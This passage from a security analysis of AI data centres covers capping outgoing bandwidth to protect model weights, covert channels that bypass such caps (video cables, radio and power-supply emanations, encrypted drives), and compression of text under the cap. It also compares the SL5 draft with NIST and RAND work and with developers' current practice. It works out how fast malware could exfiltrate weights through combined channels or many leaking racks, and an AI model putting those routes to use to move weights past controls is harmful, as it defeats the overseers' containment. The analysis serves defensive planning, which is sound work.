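| Bits per parameter | Theft takes at least 1 year | Theft takes at least 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 254 kbit/s | 51 kbit/s |
| 2.75 | 87 kbit/s | 17 kbit/s |
| 1 | 32 kbit/s | 6.3 kbit/s |

A thief can compress the weights before sending them, so a cautious developer would use one of the lower rows. If several enclaves hold the same model, the total also has to cover all of them combined, because malware could send a different part of the model from each.

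A cap of 87 kbit/s allows about 940 MB a day, which is very little for a research organisation. Thiergart and colleagues suggest three ways to stay within such a limit. The developer can put systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or remove the model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave. The most capable model could also plan an experiment and send out only the plan, which a weaker model outside the enclave would carry out.

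The cap would make it much harder to train one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange large amounts of data. Any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted drives. The draft gives a speculative example in which couriers carry updates between sites once a day. Thiergart and colleagues would prefer a secure network link if one is possible, but they aren't sure that even several encryption devices in a row could protect it against a state.

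The method also works only if the model is much larger than the output that staff need. An attacker could send out a small model within an ordinary day's traffic, and the draft requires other controls in that case.

### Exits without a cap

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* explains the principle behind egress limits, which is that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, an attacker can't steal more than 10 GB by any method. But this is true only if the 10 GB includes everything that leaves, and a device on a network cable doesn't count bits that escape by radio or through the power supply.

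The cap does help against some covert channels. Malware might try to copy the weights from an enclave to an engineer's workstation and transmit them from the workstation's video cable. TrojPix sent a file from a video cable at 2 Mbit/s, but the cap would limit the copying to 87 kbit/s, so the theft would still take a year.

Malware that transmits directly from a rack inside the enclave avoids the cap. If it matched BitJabber's 300 kbit/s while a second stream left through the network at the full 87 kbit/s, the trillion-parameter model at 2.75 bits per parameter would take 82 days to steal instead of a year. An AI rack may well leak more slowly than that, but planted hardware could be faster. This is one reason to combine the cap with shielding, power filters and hardware inspections.

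The weights could also leave on the encrypted drives. At 2.75 bits per parameter, the same model takes up 344 GB and fits on one portable drive. Someone who steals or copies the drive still needs the key, but a key is small enough to leak out despite the cap. The cap therefore depends on the draft's requirement to keep keys inside the chips. Drives also reopen the route that all 17 of the malware frameworks in ESET's survey used, so the developer has to check what the drives carry in both directions.

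### Fitting more answers under the cap

Because text compresses better than weights, a developer can tighten the cap without reducing the number of answers staff receive. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes tests of several ways to compress text using a language model's ability to predict the next token. If the sender and receiver have the same small model, the sender can use very few bits for tokens to which the model assigns a high probability and more for unlikely ones.

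An ordinary small model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18% of their original size. Add-ons trained for particular topics, such as programming or fiction, reduced this to about 10%. The compression is lossless, but the computers compressing and decompressing the text must calculate exactly the same probabilities. Tiny differences between their chips can cause a mismatch that makes the rest of the message unreadable.

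An uncompressed token takes about 17 bits, so a cap of 87 kbit/s allows roughly 5,000 tokens a second. If compression reduced the text to a tenth of its size, the developer could lower the cap to 8.7 kbit/s and still send the same answers. Stealing the trillion-parameter model through the capped connection would then take ten years.

The researchers also had Anthropic's small model Haiku attempt a problem and write ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. The much larger Opus answered them, and Haiku revised its solution. Only the ten answers, one bit each, had to cross the boundary, because Opus could work out the questions by running its own copy of Haiku. A data centre could keep its most capable model behind a very strict limit on outgoing data while a weaker model outside wrote the full responses.

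Depending on the test, Haiku then solved 7% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and Opus had solved. This is weaker evidence than it looks:

- The 72% comes from only 12 problems. On the same problems, Haiku recovered 67% by answering its own questions, without any help from Opus.
- On a set of competition mathematics problems, Haiku did slightly better alone than with Opus's answers.
- Opus had the correct solutions in front of it when it answered. A model working on an unsolved research problem wouldn't.

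The tests also covered only mathematics, science and programming problems with checkable answers. The ordinary compression results are therefore a safer basis for setting a cap.

A thief can use the same compression methods. At 1 kbit/s, a 100 KB research note would take 13 minutes to send, or 80 seconds if compressed to a tenth of its size. The malware would need a language model to compress the note, but an AI developer's computers are likely to have one. Better compression therefore helps an egress limit protect weights, but it also makes ideas easier to steal.

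### Standards that leave emanations out

The SL5 draft is unusual in covering emanations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used security standards with the needs of data centres that train leading AI models. It concludes that data-centre standards "rarely recommend sufficient emanations controls" outside classified environments.

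The SL5 draft builds on the general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The catalogue includes a control for emanations, but that control refers organisations to national policies and ties the protection to the information's security category or classification. A private company's weights may be extremely valuable without being classified, so the company may find no clear requirement to follow. The SL5 draft fills this gap by treating weights and related secrets as if they were classified.

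NIST's first draft on AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (SP 800-239; Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers threats such as malicious insiders, tampered chips and flaws in built-in software. It doesn't mention emanations or TEMPEST. It mentions side-channel attacks, but in the context of customers who share hardware.

The omission is partly due to the draft's scope. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, and the supply chain to related work, which might address shielding. But data theft can cross that boundary, since malware in the computing environment can create a signal that escapes through the building's power supply.

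Guo and Tomlinson are also less strict about isolation. Their model of an AI data centre has a gateway for outside users. They say data centres sometimes need physical air gaps to keep training data clean and legally compliant. They also write that gateways at some high-security sites "can be rate-limited", but don't suggest a rate or a way to calculate one. NIST accepted comments on the draft until late September 2026.

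RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) goes much further. It describes purpose-built SL5 facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones. These facilities can therefore have much tighter restrictions than would be practical on a research network, including fixed software, limited connections and very little physical access.

The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. A model that answers questions needs a path in and a path out. One-way links make each path easier to control, but the outgoing path could still carry stolen data unless something limits or checks what leaves.

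RAND also recommends formal verification for the most important components. Engineers write down exactly what a component should do and prove mathematically that the design does it. This can rule out whole classes of software flaws that malware might exploit. But a proof about a circuit's logic doesn't cover the radio waves or changes in current that the circuit produces, unless the engineers include those in the model.

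RAND's published summary of the design doesn't mention emanations. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and concludes that developers could build them now with proven technology. The SL5 draft, by contrast, depends on chip features that don't exist and on answers to open questions, largely because it has to support training and research.

### What developers have in place

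The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice at leading AI developers doesn't reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The institute, which hosts the Task Force, thinks developers probably won't reach SL5 before AI automates AI research unless they change their approach.

Some AI companies' security measures resemble parts of the SL5 draft. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had placed preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth around its model weights, one of more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked any internet connection that staff had not explicitly approved.

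The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework used RAND's levels directly, recommending security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The SL5 Task Force proposes one level higher for the same situation.

Bandwidth limits and offline computers protect against theft over a network, but neither blocks emanations of light, sound or radio. Confidential computing would reduce what malware could send through these emanations. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic have published design principles for running models this way. They describe how such a system should work, not what Anthropic's data centres already do.

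Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security leader from Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft. This doesn't commit the companies to following it, and according to the draft, the people acknowledged in it don't necessarily endorse all of its contents.

### A few kilobits per second, or less?

The SL5 draft doesn't set a limit for covert channels. MIRI would tolerate a few kilobits per second, mainly because weights are so large. In a treaty setting, such a channel would also be too slow to train a model across hidden connections and almost useless for secretly running one across several sites.

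This limit protects a developer less than MIRI's example of a 70-billion-parameter model suggests, because the example uses 8 bits per parameter. At 2.75 bits per parameter, leaking the model at 5 kbit/s would take about 15 months instead of more than three years.

MIRI's limit also applies to each rack or group of racks, so the leaks can add up. If malware controlled 100 groups and each leaked 5 kbit/s, they could send a trillion-parameter model stored at 2.75 bits per parameter in 64 days. It would be difficult for the attacker to compromise all the groups and separate their signals. Still, a developer should set the limit for the whole site and then divide it among the groups.

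The case for a lower limit is that keys and ideas contain little data. RAND's 2024 report left model architecture out of its scope partly because it is small enough to leave through a network or "in the mind of an engineer". But a lower limit would protect some kinds of secret more than others. The table compares 5 kbit/s with a limit a thousand times lower. Reaching the lower limit would take about 30 dB of extra shielding or noise if the signal was already well below the noise.

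| What the thief sends | At 5 kbit/s | At 5 bit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 0.05 seconds | 51 seconds |
| Research note, 100 KB | Under 3 minutes | 44 hours |
| 1 GB of documents | 19 days | 51 years |
| 1 trillion parameters at 2.75 bits | 17 years | 17,000 years |

For a key, the extra protection makes almost no practical difference. To keep a 256-bit key safe for a year by limiting the channel's rate alone, a developer would have to hold it to one bit every 34 hours. It is far more realistic to keep the key inside a chip that never releases it.

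For a single large model, a limit of 5 kbit/s across the whole site may already be low enough. The lower limit helps most on computers that hold large collections of documents. Malware would need decades to send the whole collection, though it could still send the one valuable note in two days if it could recognise it.
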